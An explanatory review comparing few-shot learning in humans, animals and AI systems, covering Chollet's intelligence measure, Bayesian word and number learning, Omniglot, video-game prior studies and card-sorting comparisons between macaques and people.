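# Few-shot learning in humans compared with machines, and the role of conscious planning

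## What does it mean to learn from few examples?

Few-shot learning means learning a new concept, rule or task from a handful of examples or trials, and one-shot learning means learning it from one. People do this constantly. Someone who has seen a single Segway can usually pick out others among similar-looking vehicles (Irie and Lake, *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, 2024), and children can remember a new word after encountering it once. *Learning from Very Few Samples* (Lu, Gong and colleagues, 2020) notes that machine-learning programs have typically needed hundreds or thousands of labelled examples for comparable tasks. Sample efficiency, a more general notion, is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. One line of thought attributes the human ability to the prefrontal cortex,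 the front part of the frontal lobes, and specifically to the conscious planning it is thought to support.

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) compared people with a learning program on a computer game with ladders, platforms and a princess at the top. The forty players were unfamiliar with the game, had no instructions and did not know at first which figure on the screen was theirs. They finished in just under a minute, using about 3,000 key presses or other inputs. The program, one of the time built to seek out novelty when rewards are rare, needed about 4 million, some 1,300 times as many. The team then redrew the game with meaningless textures but kept the rules the same. Forty new players took about two minutes and 6,500 inputs, while the program again took about 4 million, so the human advantage halved.

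The effect was far bigger in a second, larger game. People finished it in 1.8 minutes on average with ordinary graphics. When the team hid every visual cue about what the objects were, where they were and which surfaces would bear weight, the average rose to 20 minutes and players wandered almost at random. Many gave up, so the average for those who finished probably understates the difficulty. Even these players could still use some of what they already knew, since things fell downwards and the left arrow moved the figure left.

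So the count of inputs covers only part of what a player has learned from, and it also depends on conventions. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents a collection of games without instructions, on which the median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. It uses a measure called action efficiency, which is the number of moves a player needs to solve an environment on first contact, compared with the number people need. Moves made to find out the rules count, as do moves made to carry out a strategy. Thinking doesn't count, so someone who ponders for ten minutes and then moves once has used one action, and so has an AI model that writes pages of reasoning before a move. The human baseline is a mid-ranked player among those who completed the level, which excludes everyone who didn't. The format also matters. When *DiG-bench* (2026) imitated five of the games in text, the human advantage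 in steps did not reappear.

### Three periods of learning

*Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (Wang, 2020) describes learning as nested processes that run at different speeds. Over many generations, evolution shapes what an animal starts life with, including ways of moving and perhaps some expectations about how objects behave. Over a lifetime, the animal learns the general structure of its surroundings, which for a person may include how video games tend to work. Within a single new task, it learns the particulars, such as where the key is in one game. Each slower process makes the faster one inside it more efficient. For example, an animal is born with the tendency to form place cells, brain cells that fire when it is in one particular spot, but it has to learn the map of any given place from experience.

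AI has a similar arrangement called meta-learning, or learning to learn. An inner loop learns one task from limited data, and an outer loop adjusts the learner's starting point so that the inner loop does better on the next task. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) compares the outer loop to evolution and the inner loop to individual learning, and points out that tuning the starting point makes sense only if the time or data for each task is limited.

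For a language model, pretraining roughly corresponds to a lifetime. It is the long first stage in which developers fit the network's connection strengths to a very large body of text. Some deep-learning researchers instead compare pretraining with evolution, arguing that the human brain already embodies the experience of its ancestors. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) reports that argument and accepts that people have a much richer starting point, but takes no position on how much of it is inherited.

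Researchers disagree about how much knowledge animals can inherit. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, argues that most animal behaviour is encoded in the genome, and that animals learn rapidly because they are born with highly structured brain wiring. The full wiring diagram would not fit in the genome, so the genome must encode a compressed version. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, places more emphasis on the limits of inheritance. Natural selection can encode only features of the world that affect survival and stay stable for very long periods, and most of the resulting knowledge is ancient and shared with other primates. If so, inherited knowledge of this kind cannot by itself explain an advantage that people have over chimpanzees.

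Starting ahead is also different from learning faster. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, networks that began from a compressed "genome" performed better at first than networks with random connections, but then followed the same learning curve. Someone who saw only the scores after brief practice could mistake a head start for faster learning.

Comparisons of how efficiently people and machines learn depend heavily on which periods of learning one counts. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* recounts a 2015 comparison on the Atari game Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes before time runs out. A professional gamer had about two hours of practice. The Deep Q-Network (DQN), an early program that learned Atari games by trial and error from the screen image, had about 924 hours and still scored less than a tenth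 as much. If we count only the time spent on Frostbite, the gamer was hundreds of times more efficient.

The comparison looks different when it includes the gamer's life before the game. If the gamer was twenty years old and had been awake sixteen hours a day, that adds up to about 117,000 hours of experience. This is more than a hundred times the network's 924 hours, which were all the experience it ever had because it started from scratch. Evolution adds to the gamer's total by an amount that nobody can express in hours. Most of the gamer's waking hours had nothing to do with the game, and they also taught the gamer to talk, cook and cross a road. A reviewer of the 2016 paper objected that the person and the network were solving different tasks, because only the person arrived with years of relevant experience. The authors agreed and replied that this was their point, since people never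 start from scratch and machines meant to learn like people should not have to either.

Present-day language models show the opposite pattern from the DQN. Irie and Lake estimate that the best ones train on trillions of words, while a child learns language from millions. Yet once trained, such a model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions. The claim that people "need less data than AI" may therefore be true if one counts all of a model's training data, but false if one counts only the examples for the new task.

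### Skill relative to experience and priors

Chollet, who was then at Google and later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, tried to build this accounting into a definition of intelligence. Skill alone is poor evidence, Chollet argues, because developers can "buy" it. They can write the solution into the program, or supply so much data that the program has already met nearly every situation. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but less accomplished players found reliable ways to defeat it within days of its public release. On Chollet's definition, intelligence is the efficiency with which a learner acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and how far the tasks demand generalisation. Priors are whatever the learner assumes or knows before it sees the new examples. In slightly simplified notation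 the formula is:

$$I=\operatorname{Avg}_{T}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_{C}p_C\,\frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T+E_{T,C}}\right]$$

Here *T* is a task, and *C* is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of experience that brings the learner up to the required level of skill, *θ*. The weight *ω* is the value someone places on the task, and *p* is the probability of that curriculum. The important part is the fraction. Chollet measures everything in it against the length of the shortest program that solves the task:

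- *P*, the priors, is the share of that solution which the learner already contains at the start.
- *E*, the experience, adds up the relevant information at each step of practice that is still new to the learner.
- *GD*, the generalisation difficulty, is the share that neither the learner's starting state nor the shortest solution to the practice material provides.

In an invented example, two learners reach the same skill on a task whose generalisation difficulty is 0.2 for both. One starts with priors of 0.1 and needs experience of 0.4, so its score is 0.2 divided by 0.5, or 0.4. The other starts with priors of 0.6 and needs experience of 0.2, so its score is 0.2 divided by 0.8, or 0.25. The second learner scores lower despite needing half the experience, because its priors were so much higher.

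Nobody can calculate the formula in practice, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that solves a task, and Chollet accepts that fully measuring prior knowledge would be impractical. He advises comparing only learners that have similar priors, can learn the same range of tasks and can reach the same fixed level of skill. The Frostbite comparison fails on priors, and also on skill, because the network never got near the gamer's score. Priors are hard to compare because psychologists have not settled which knowledge is innate in people, and it is hard to know what an AI model's training data contained. Chollet's own puzzles, small coloured grids with about three worked examples each, were meant to require only basic ideas of objects, number, space and goals. But when the ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on a later version, the model's reasoning used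 the puzzles' code for turning numbers into colours, which the prompt had not mentioned. The foundation took this as strong evidence that such puzzles were well represented in the training data.

Anyone who applies the definition must also decide where learning starts. If a language model's learning starts before pretraining, the trillions of words it was trained on count as experience; if it starts afterward, they count as priors. Both terms are in the denominator, but the choice still matters because the priors term can never exceed 1, whereas the experience term grows each time a slow learner has to see the same fact again. A tester who only counts moves in a new game leaves the priors out altogether.

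The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether a notion as broad as intelligence can be reduced to efficient skill acquisition, though it accepts that such efficiency is one sign of intelligence. Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one either. The dispute matters little for few-shot learning, which is about how efficiently a system learns, whether or not we call that intelligence.

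### Memory, control and planning

A neural network can learn in two ways. In-weight learning makes lasting changes to the strengths of its connections, called weights. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged while the network adapts to the material it is processing at that moment. Suppose a model is told that "skip" means A, "jump" means B and "jump twice" means B B. If it then answers A A to "skip twice", it has applied a rule from those examples without changing its weights. Irie and Lake describe how slow in-weight learning, through practice on many small problems of this sort, can produce a network that learns quickly in context.

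The hypothesis about people is framed in terms of working memory and executive function. Working memory is the small amount of information that a person can hold and manipulate at once. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers in one's head exceeds it. Executive function is a group of abilities that hold goals in mind, direct attention, suppress habits and switch between rules. In the larger of the Berkeley games, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door, which requires keeping the door in mind while walking somewhere else, and dropping the plan if the key turns out to be useless. The prefrontal cortex supports working memory and this kind of control, but evidence for the importance of the brain region is not automatically evidence for the importance of the abilities, or vice versa.

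Psychologists and AI researchers also distinguish two ways of learning what to do. A model-free learner, such as the DQN, learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards in which situations. A model-based learner learns how the world works, for instance that landing on a white ice floe adds a block to the igloo, and uses that knowledge to choose actions. The difference matters when the goal changes. A competent Frostbite player asked to get the lowest possible score, or to finish each level at the last possible moment, could probably adjust at once, but the DQN would have needed retraining. People seem to use both methods, and a skill that begins as model-based tends to become habitual with practice. Wang cites proposals that parts of the prefrontal cortex help determine which method a person uses.

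Explicit planning is narrower than model-based learning. It means representing the possible consequences of actions before acting, as when a player thinks "if I jump now, the bird will hit me". A learner can benefit from a model of the world without planning each time it chooses an action. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* discusses the idea that the brain uses its model to rehearse during rest or dreaming, and that this rehearsal trains habits that later work without planning.

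Planning need not be conscious. A chess program plans by searching through millions of future positions, and hardly anyone thinks it has experiences. The word "conscious" is also ambiguous. The philosopher Ned Block distinguished phenomenal consciousness, which is what it feels like to have an experience, from access consciousness, which is the availability of information for reasoning, speech and the control of action. Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues adopt this distinction in *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022), but note that some consciousness researchers reject it. It is useful here because experimenters can test access, at least roughly, by asking people what they noticed, while it is much harder to test whether a feeling accompanies the information.

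### The hypothesis in four claims

The idea that people learn fast because they plan consciously contains at least four claims:

1. People learn new things from less data or experience than other animals and machines do.
2. Prefrontal executive function is the reason.
3. Executive function speeds up learning by means of explicit planning.
4. The planning must be conscious, at least in the sense of access.

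Different authors hold different parts of this view, and no standard theory combines all four. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* argues that people need less experience than the neural networks of its day and that model-based planning is an essential ingredient of human intelligence, but its argument does not depend on consciousness. Lu and colleagues mention neurobiological work that attributes the human ability to the prefrontal cortex and working memory, especially in combination with earlier experience, but in the same sentence they call the basis of that ability "a profound mystery". The claim about consciousness is closest to the view of Juliani and colleagues, who link conscious access to learning new skills quickly and leave phenomenal experience aside. Zador's emphasis on inherited wiring suggests an alternative to the prefrontal explanation, or perhaps a complement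 to it, since evolution presumably shaped the prefrontal cortex too.

One of these claims can be false while others are true. People might learn from fewer examples mainly because they have better priors, with executive function contributing little. Executive function might matter because it keeps the right rule in working memory, without any looking ahead. Planning might help but work just as well outside awareness. The word "must" is also ambiguous. If a machine learns an unfamiliar game in a few moves without planning, then planning is not necessary for fast learning in general, but people may still depend on it. To find out whether they do, researchers have to study people, for example by occupying their working memory or testing what they can learn without noticing.

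## How can people learn from so few examples?

A fair test of one-shot learning needs concepts that are new to the participants but of a kind that people ordinarily learn. Letters from unfamiliar alphabets meet both requirements. In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015) tested people on Omniglot, their collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 writing systems. Omniglot includes the pen strokes as well as the finished images.

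Forty people saw one image of an unfamiliar character and had to find another drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. Their error rate was 4.5%, compared with 95% for guessing. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) noted in *The Omniglot challenge* that participants answered quickly and earned nothing extra for accuracy, so they could probably have done better. A program that compared the shapes directly, by measuring the distance between the two patterns of ink, had an error rate of 38.8%, and the best neural network at the time had one of 8.0%.

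Other participants drew new versions of a character after seeing it once, or made up new characters for an alphabet after seeing a few of its characters. The study did not score these drawings because it used them as the standard for judging machines. But someone who can draw a new version of a character has learned more from the one image than a template to match against.

### New words

Children do something similar with words, though less completely than the phrase "one-shot learning" suggests. In *Acquiring a Single New Word* (1978), Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett introduced three- and four-year-olds to the word "chromium" as the name for olive green. An adult asked each child to bring the chromium tray and not the other one, which the adult identified by its familiar colour. This contrast let the child pick the right tray without knowing the new word. About a week later, many of the children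 remembered something about the word, such as that it named a colour, but learning which colour took much longer. Psychologists call the first, partial step fast mapping.

Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum, in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (2007), studied how far people extend a new word. Adults and young children saw either one or three objects with an invented name such as "fep", and then picked out other feps. After one Dalmatian, they accepted other Dalmatians and, less consistently, other kinds of dog. After three Dalmatians, they mostly chose only Dalmatians. The extra examples narrowed the meaning even though nobody had told them that a terrier was not a fep, and three Dalmatians are just as compatible with "dog" as one is.

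The ability to learn from few examples comes partly from experience. Irie and Lake cite findings that children become better at learning words as they develop, partly because of what they have already learned.

### The Bayesian account

Any small set of examples fits many concepts. Three Dalmatians fit "Dalmatian", "dog", "animal" and "spotted thing". A Bayesian learner ranks such candidates by combining how plausible each one was beforehand with how strongly it predicts the examples. For a hypothesis *h* and examples *X*, Bayes's rule is:

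$$P(h\mid X)=\frac{P(X\mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'}P(X\mid h')\,P(h')}$$

*P(h)* is the prior, and *P(X | h)* is the likelihood, the probability of getting these examples if *h* is the true concept. The denominator adds up the same product for every candidate, so that the results sum to 1. If someone draws *n* examples at random from a concept with |*h*| members, each example has a probability of 1/|*h*|, and the likelihood is (1/|*h*|)<sup>*n*</sup>. Each example that fits both a small concept and a large one therefore makes the small one more probable relative to the large one.

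A number game from Tenenbaum's doctoral thesis, *A Bayesian Framework for Concept Learning* (1999), makes this concrete. A hidden rule picks out some of the numbers from 1 to 100, and the player sees four of them: 16, 8, 2 and 64. All four are even, and all four are powers of two. There are 50 even numbers in the range but only 6 powers of two (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, leaving out 1). If the rule were "even numbers", it would be a striking coincidence to draw four powers of two in a row. The likelihoods put a number on the coincidence:

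$$\frac{(1/6)^4}{(1/50)^4}=\left(\frac{50}{6}\right)^4\approx 4{,}800$$

After the first number alone, the ratio is only about 8 to 1. It rises to about 69 after two numbers, 579 after three and 4,800 after four. If the player initially thought "even numbers" was ten times as likely a rule as "powers of two", the two rules would be nearly level after 16, with "even numbers" slightly ahead. After all four numbers, "powers of two" would lead by about 480 to 1. If these were the only two candidates, the player should then think there is about a 1 in 480 chance that 10 belongs to the concept, and be certain that 32 does.

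The likelihood alone, however, does not explain why people choose "powers of two". "Powers of two except 32" has only five members, so it makes the four examples about twice as likely as "powers of two" does. The list "2, 8, 16 and 64, and nothing else" makes them five times as likely. People reject such rules because they seem contrived, or in Bayesian terms, because their prior is very low. Without a prior that favours some concepts over others, people could conclude almost nothing from four examples.

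The narrowing also depends on how the examples were chosen. Suppose an experimenter grabs the three nearest toys, which happen to be Dalmatians, and then says whether each is a fep. All three are Dalmatians only because those toys were closest, so they give no reason to prefer the narrow meaning.

Bayes's rule specifies what a learner should conclude, but not how a brain might reach that conclusion. Vision researchers apply the same mathematics to ordinary seeing. An image of a bear may come from a toy nearby or a large animal far away, and knowing how big bears usually are helps the viewer tell which. People don't experience this as reasoning. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* (Peters, DiCarlo and colleagues, 2024) brings together supporters of two rival theories. One holds that the brain uses a model of how the world produces images,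 and the other that it has learned direct routes from images to answers. Both sides agree that the brain's method is unknown and may combine the two. So even if people's choices closely matched Bayes's rule, that would not be evidence that they had consciously weighed the alternatives.

### Letters as drawing programs

Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), the model that Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum built for Omniglot, extends this account to handwriting. Its hypotheses are short programs for drawing a character. For a single image, the model multiplies three probabilities:

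$$P(\psi,\theta,I)=P(\psi)\,P(\theta\mid\psi)\,P(I\mid\theta)$$

Here *ψ* is the general plan of the character, *θ* is one particular drawing of it, and *I* is the image. To produce a plan, BPL picks a number of strokes, assembles each one from a library of small pen movements, and sets where it starts in relation to earlier strokes. It then adds the wobble, shift and change of size that distinguish one drawing from the next, and lays ink along the path. The first term, *P(ψ)*, is the prior, which makes common combinations of strokes more probable than unusual ones. BPL learns these probabilities from the images and pen strokes of 964 characters in 30 alphabets, none of which appear in the tests.

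To learn a new character from an image, BPL first uses fast methods to find possible programs, each of which breaks the shape into strokes in a different way. A slower search then refines the most promising few. BPL adjusts these programs to fit each of the 20 test images and calculates how probable that image is, given the example. It chooses the most probable image.

BPL made 3.3% errors, slightly fewer than people. When Lake and colleagues removed its learned knowledge of how drawings of one character vary, errors rose to 11.0%, and when they made it treat every character as a single stroke, errors rose to 14.0%. In the drawing test, judges saw nine human versions of a character beside nine by BPL and correctly identified the machine's set 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. Only 3 of 48 judges did reliably better than chance. When judges watched films of the characters being drawn,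 they were right 59% of the time, so BPL's order and direction of strokes were less convincing than its finished drawings.

The result most relevant to sample efficiency came when the team retrained the models on just five alphabets, because most people know only one or two. BPL's error rate was 4.3% with one set of five and 4.0% with another. A standard neural network's error rate rose from 13.5% with 30 alphabets to 24.0% and 22.3% with five. BPL needed fewer alphabets because its designers had built in the idea that characters consist of pen strokes. The result is therefore good evidence that a suitable prior is enough for human-level performance on this task, but weaker evidence that people use the same prior. Lake and colleagues do think that people recognise new letters partly by working out how to draw them. They suggest looking for this in the premotor cortex, a region that prepares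 movements, rather than in the areas usually associated with deliberate thought.

### Omniglot after 2015

The 2015 paper concluded that people were still far better than machines at learning new concepts. That is no longer true of recognising a letter from one example. Developers turned to meta-learning, which trains a network on tens of thousands of small one-shot problems. Irie and Lake explain that the labels change from one problem to the next, so the network has to rely on the examples it has just been given. By 2018 one such network had an error rate of only 1.5% on characters from the same alphabet, a third of the human rate. *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2026) cites a method that, given one example of each character, is 98.7% accurate at choosing among 20 characters and 99.9% accurate at choosing among five characters. Leading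 methods now often differ by less than one percentage point.

Many of these scores come from an easier test than the one people took. The choices come from different alphabets, which makes them easier to tell apart, and the networks train on far more characters, including rotated copies that count as new ones. Lake and colleagues retrained a leading method, the prototypical network, under the original conditions. Its error rate rose from 4.0% to 13.7%, and to about 30% when it trained on only five alphabets. In 2019, people's advantage was that they needed so little practice with other alphabets.

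Machines took longer to learn the other Omniglot tasks. *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling* (2020) combined neural networks with drawing programs so that one model could do several of them. The model in *Drawing out of Distribution with Neuro-Symbolic Generative Models* (Liang, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2022) matched the best existing results on a subset of the tasks that included classification and drawing. In *Latent Representation Matters* (2024), Boutin, Mukherji and colleagues described the gap in one-shot drawing as "almost closed", because their image generators produced sketches about as recognisable and varied as human ones. However, two other neural networks scored the sketches, and the main tests used simple sketches of objects, after training on 550 categories with 500 drawings each.

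Zou and Kurtz (2024), in *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for 'True' One-Shot Concept Learning*, instead gave their model no background characters to learn from. The model represents a character as a few overlapping blobs of ink and generates variations from those. Twenty judges could not tell its characters from human ones, identifying them correctly 52.33% of the time. But when choosing among 20 characters from the same alphabet, it was wrong 29% of the time, several times the human error rate. This suggests that drawing characters convincingly takes less prior knowledge than recognizing them accurately. The model still had some prior knowledge, since its designers chose how to represent shapes and tuned two settings on separate characters.

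General-purpose AI models perform less consistently with unfamiliar symbols. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could tell if one Omniglot character was a rotated copy of another. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since replaced by newer models, were right about 76% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-5.2 scored 99.5% with photographs of objects, which suggests that it relied on recognising what was shown. The team did not test people, and the task involves comparing shapes more than learning a concept. *KamonBench* (2026) compares people and models directly on a task with ten examples of Japanese family crests. GPT 5.4 made 3 errors and outperformed 56% of the human participants, while Claude Opus 4.7 made 10 errors and outperformed none of them. Neither study supports a general human lead in learning from a few pictures.

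### A game without familiar cues

If people learn quickly because of what they already know, hiding the cues that let them use that knowledge should slow them down. Dubey and colleagues tested this with the larger of their two games, in which the player must take a key to a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. They made several versions with the same layout, shortest route and reward, which came only at the end. A different group of 120 people played each version. The only instructions were to use the arrow keys and finish as quickly as possible.

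| What the team changed | Average minutes | Average deaths | Different game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders looked normal but needed a zigzag of key presses | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects became plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Textures hid which surfaces would bear weight | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Objects had misleading appearances, such as spikes that looked like ice cream | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
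| Textures hid the surfaces, and no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Objects became plain blocks among many dummy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All the cues about objects and surfaces disappeared together | 20 | 40 | about nine times the original |

Players saved time by recognizing objects, but they benefited more from knowing where the objects were. With plain blocks, they could still see which spots were worth visiting, but the dummy blocks removed that information. The team gave first place to this tendency to explore distinct objects and second place to the assumption that things that look alike behave alike. The gap between them is small. Each was tested by changing a version of the game that was already harder, and the changes added 3.4 and 2.9 minutes respectively.

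Dubey and colleagues noticed that infants acquire the same kinds of knowledge in roughly this order. Infants have a basic notion of objects by two months and group things by similarity at three to five months, but they don't recognise individual objects quickly, or reliably tell a safe step from a drop, until about eighteen months or later. The parallel is suggestive, but it is based on a few priors in one game.

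The altered screens might have been harder to see. To check, the team made similar changes to their smaller game and gave it to a learning program with no knowledge of keys or ladders. Hiding what objects were, where they were or which surfaces were solid did not significantly affect the program's performance. But when similar things no longer looked alike, it needed almost twice as many moves. The researchers think this is because its type of neural network has a built-in tendency to treat similar patterns alike. Whatever the reason, people's poorer performance in that version is harder to attribute to human knowledge alone.

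Prior knowledge can also mislead. In a simple game with a princess and rewards hidden in empty space, thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### What remains for control and planning

Players in the hardest version could still rely on normal gravity and arrow keys. When the team turned the original game on its side so that gravity pulled sideways, the average time rose to nearly 3 minutes, and reversing the arrow keys had about the same effect. The researchers also built a version that hid the visual cues, reversed gravity and scrambled the keys. Even they found it extremely hard, though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. All the versions left other priors in place, such as the expectation that a game has a goal and that moving up or to the right usually means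 progress.

The results therefore give a minimum for the contribution of prior knowledge. In the larger game, visual cues alone made an elevenfold difference to playing time, and probably more, given the dropouts and the 30-minute limit. Learning programs of the time could not solve that game at all, so this effect cannot be expressed as a share of the human advantage over machines. In the smaller game, where a comparison exists, people who saw only meaningless textures were still about 600 times as efficient as the program. Part of that remaining advantage comes from the priors that players kept, and part from the weakness of one 2017 program, which had to learn even to interpret the screen. How much comes from control and planning is unknown.

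The effects of knowledge and planning also don't simply add together. When the key and the door looked like plain blocks, only 42 of 120 players reached the key first, compared with nearly everyone in the original game. Someone who doesn't know that a block is a key can't plan to fetch it, however good they are at planning. But hiding the cues would slow players just as much whether they used their knowledge to think ahead or relied on habits, such as jumping over anything that looks like a monster, so the slowdown doesn't show which they did. EMPA, a game-playing program that learned simple games about as fast as people, doesn't separate the effects of knowledge and planning either, because it has both built-in knowledge and a planner.

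Another question is how people acquire such useful priors. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts that a teenager's thirty hours of driving practice leave out a lifetime of other experience, but he argues that no existing algorithm could take eighteen years of varied experience and then learn to drive in thirty hours. On this view, part of the human advantage is how people turn experience into reusable knowledge. This issue is closely related to the dispute over how much data a childhood contains.

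The Omniglot tasks required little planning. Participants could see the example and the choices together, and they did not have to work out a series of actions. BPL matched their performance by searching for the best explanation of a shape, without considering the consequences of any action. Executive function could matter more in the games, especially where old habits fail. Players with reversed arrow keys had to stop themselves from pressing the key that felt right, and they still finished in about 3 minutes. This quick adjustment fits the idea that executive control helps people learn, but Dubey and colleagues did not measure executive control or occupy players' working memory, so they could not tell whether it was responsible.

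## Do people learn faster than other animals?

People usually learn tasks with arbitrary rules several times faster than monkeys and apes, and sometimes more than ten times faster. But many animals learn certain things from a single experience, so speed depends on the task as well as the species. Species are also hard to compare because, like a gamer and a neural network, they come to the task with different histories.

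In the closest comparison, *A Comparison of Rapid Rule-Learning Strategies in Humans and Monkeys*, Goudar, Kim and colleagues (2024) gave four adult macaques and ten people a version of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which measures how readily someone finds a rule and drops it when it changes. On each trial, the player chose one of four objects on a screen. Each object combined a colour, a pattern and a shape, such as a blue polka-dotted triangle. Each of the twelve possible features (four colours, four patterns and four shapes) appeared on exactly one object per trial. One feature was the hidden rule. If it was "triangle", the triangle was the right choice whatever its colour and pattern. Once the player had clearly learned the rule, it changed without warning.

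To show that they had learned a new rule, the macaques and one group of five people had to get at least eight answers right in a row, or 16 out of 20. The macaques needed an average of 27.8 trials and the people needed 6.5, so the people were 4.3 times as fast. These counts must leave out the final run of correct answers, because 6.5 is less than eight. Another group of five people had an easier standard, five in a row or 8 out of 10, and needed 6.0 trials. When the researchers applied the easier standard to the macaques, their average fell to 20.6, so the people were 3.4 times as fast.

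### How fast could a perfect player be?

Suppose a player has no idea which of the twelve features is the rule and picks an object. If the choice is right, the rule must be one of that object's three features. If it is wrong, the rule must be one of the other nine. On the next trial the features are combined differently, so the player can separate candidates that appeared together before.

After a rule change, the first error tells the player that the old rule has gone and also leaves nine candidates. At least one of the next four objects will have three live candidates, because three eliminated features can spoil at most three objects. Choosing that object leaves three candidates if it is right, which happens a third of the time, and six if it is wrong. With three candidates left, the player can test one. A third of the time it is the rule, and otherwise one more trial separates the other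 two, so the average is 5/3 trials. With six left, the best possible choice halves them, which makes the average 8/3. Starting from nine, the average is therefore:

$$E_9=1+\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{5}{3}+\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{8}{3}=\tfrac{10}{3}\approx 3.3$$

Including the first error, this comes to about 4.3 trials, or slightly more when the candidates don't divide evenly among the objects. People were not much slower, taking 6 or 6.5 trials.

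A much simpler player follows a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift. It sticks with one feature as long as choosing it is rewarded, and switches to another at random as soon as it is not. It remembers only one feature at a time, so it may go back to features that earlier trials have already ruled out. In the researchers' simulation, this player needed 13.3 trials under the easier standard, fewer than the macaques' 20.6.

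### Why the monkeys were slower

The macaques' strategy was more sophisticated than win-stay, lose-shift. Goudar and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate from each player's choices how strongly the player favoured each feature on each trial. Both species usually considered a few features at once and drew conclusions about features they had not chosen. For example, if a player was considering "red" and "triangle" and a blue triangle turned out to be wrong, the player became more likely to choose red.

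The monkeys lost time in three ways:

- They kept following the old rule for several trials after it had stopped working, which psychologists call perseveration.
- They sometimes chose an object that had none of the features they were considering, even after they had found the rule. Simulated players that lapsed as often as the monkeys took about as long to complete the final stage.
- They were slow to drop wrong candidates. If the rule is "red" and the monkey is also considering "triangle", every red triangle brings a reward and seems to support both. Only a triangle of another colour, or a red object of another shape, can separate them. The monkeys gave too little weight to this evidence, and this cost them more trials than either of the other two problems.

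The win-stay, lose-shift player makes none of these mistakes, which is how it beats the monkeys with so little memory. All three mistakes look like weak executive control. People with frontal-lobe damage also perseverate and make random errors on card-sorting tests. This resemblance suggests that the monkeys had weak executive control too, but they may instead have explored on purpose or mistaken a change of rule for bad luck. The task also needs little planning, because even a perfect player, who chooses objects for what they will reveal, looks only one step ahead.

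Rats also test simple rules one after another. In *Abstract rule learning promotes cognitive flexibility in complex environments across species* (Bähner, Popov and colleagues, 2025), rats chose between two levers, each with a light and a loudspeaker above it. Any of eight rules could apply, such as "follow the sound", "go left" or "alternate". The rats' performance typically jumped from poor to good within a single trial, whereas a rat learning the right response to every combination of cues should have improved gradually. But the rats were slow to give up wrong strategies. They typically followed one for about 14 trials before trying another, even though the feedback was completely reliable.

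### Did the people have an unfair advantage?

The macaques had already had a great deal of training by the time of the comparison. All four had learned at least one other memory task. For this one, they spent one or two sessions learning to look at targets. They then had 20 to 25 sessions with objects that differed in only one respect, such as colour, and about 25 more with objects that differed in two, before they saw the full version. To move up a stage, a monkey typically had to manage at least 20 rule changes in a 90-minute session.

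The first group of people got a full explanation, including that one of the twelve features was correct and that it might change. The researchers told the five people in the second group only that they should use the arrow keys, that they would learn whether each choice was correct, and that they should get as many right as possible. They worked out the structure of the task within a couple of rules and then learned new rules about as fast as the first group. So people's advantage did not come from the full explanation. But even the short instructions told people what the goal was and what the feedback meant, which the monkeys had to discover.

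People's lead was thus much larger in learning the task than in learning each new rule. They understood the task in a few minutes, while the monkeys took about fifty sessions. But the people were mostly in their twenties and had years of experience with school, computers and presumably other puzzles with right and wrong answers. The monkeys' sessions had to make up for some of that experience. Nobody has tested people who have never taken a test, or monkeys that grew up taking them, which would settle how much this experience matters.

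The monkeys and people also differed in motivation and in how they answered. The monkeys worked for food, while the people received a small payment that did not depend on how well they did. The monkeys chose an object by looking at it for 0.8 seconds, and the people pressed a key. Goudar and colleagues suggest that eye movements may encourage riskier choices and that the effort of pressing keys may make people more careful. They didn't test people with eye movements, so the different ways of answering could explain part of the gap. Lack of practice probably doesn't explain it, because the monkeys learned more than 3,200 rules during testing and their performance had levelled off.

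### Learning sets and sequences

With enough practice, monkeys can learn some new problems from one trial. In experiments published in 1949, the psychologist Harry Harlow showed rhesus monkeys a pair of objects, one of which hid food. After several trials with one pair, the monkeys got a new pair. At first they learned each pair gradually. After a few hundred pairs, they were almost always right on the second trial, repeating their first choice if it had hidden food and switching if it had not. Harlow called this a learning set, and AI researchers have since reproduced the effect in a neural network.

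Other primates form learning sets at different speeds. *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (Cantlon and Piantadosi, 2024) cites an analysis in which apes learned faster than African and Asian monkeys, which in turn learned faster than prosimians, the group that includes lemurs. People, including young children, needed a fraction of the trials that apes and monkeys did. The paper also gives figures for two other tasks, finding the odd one out of three objects and telling sequences apart.

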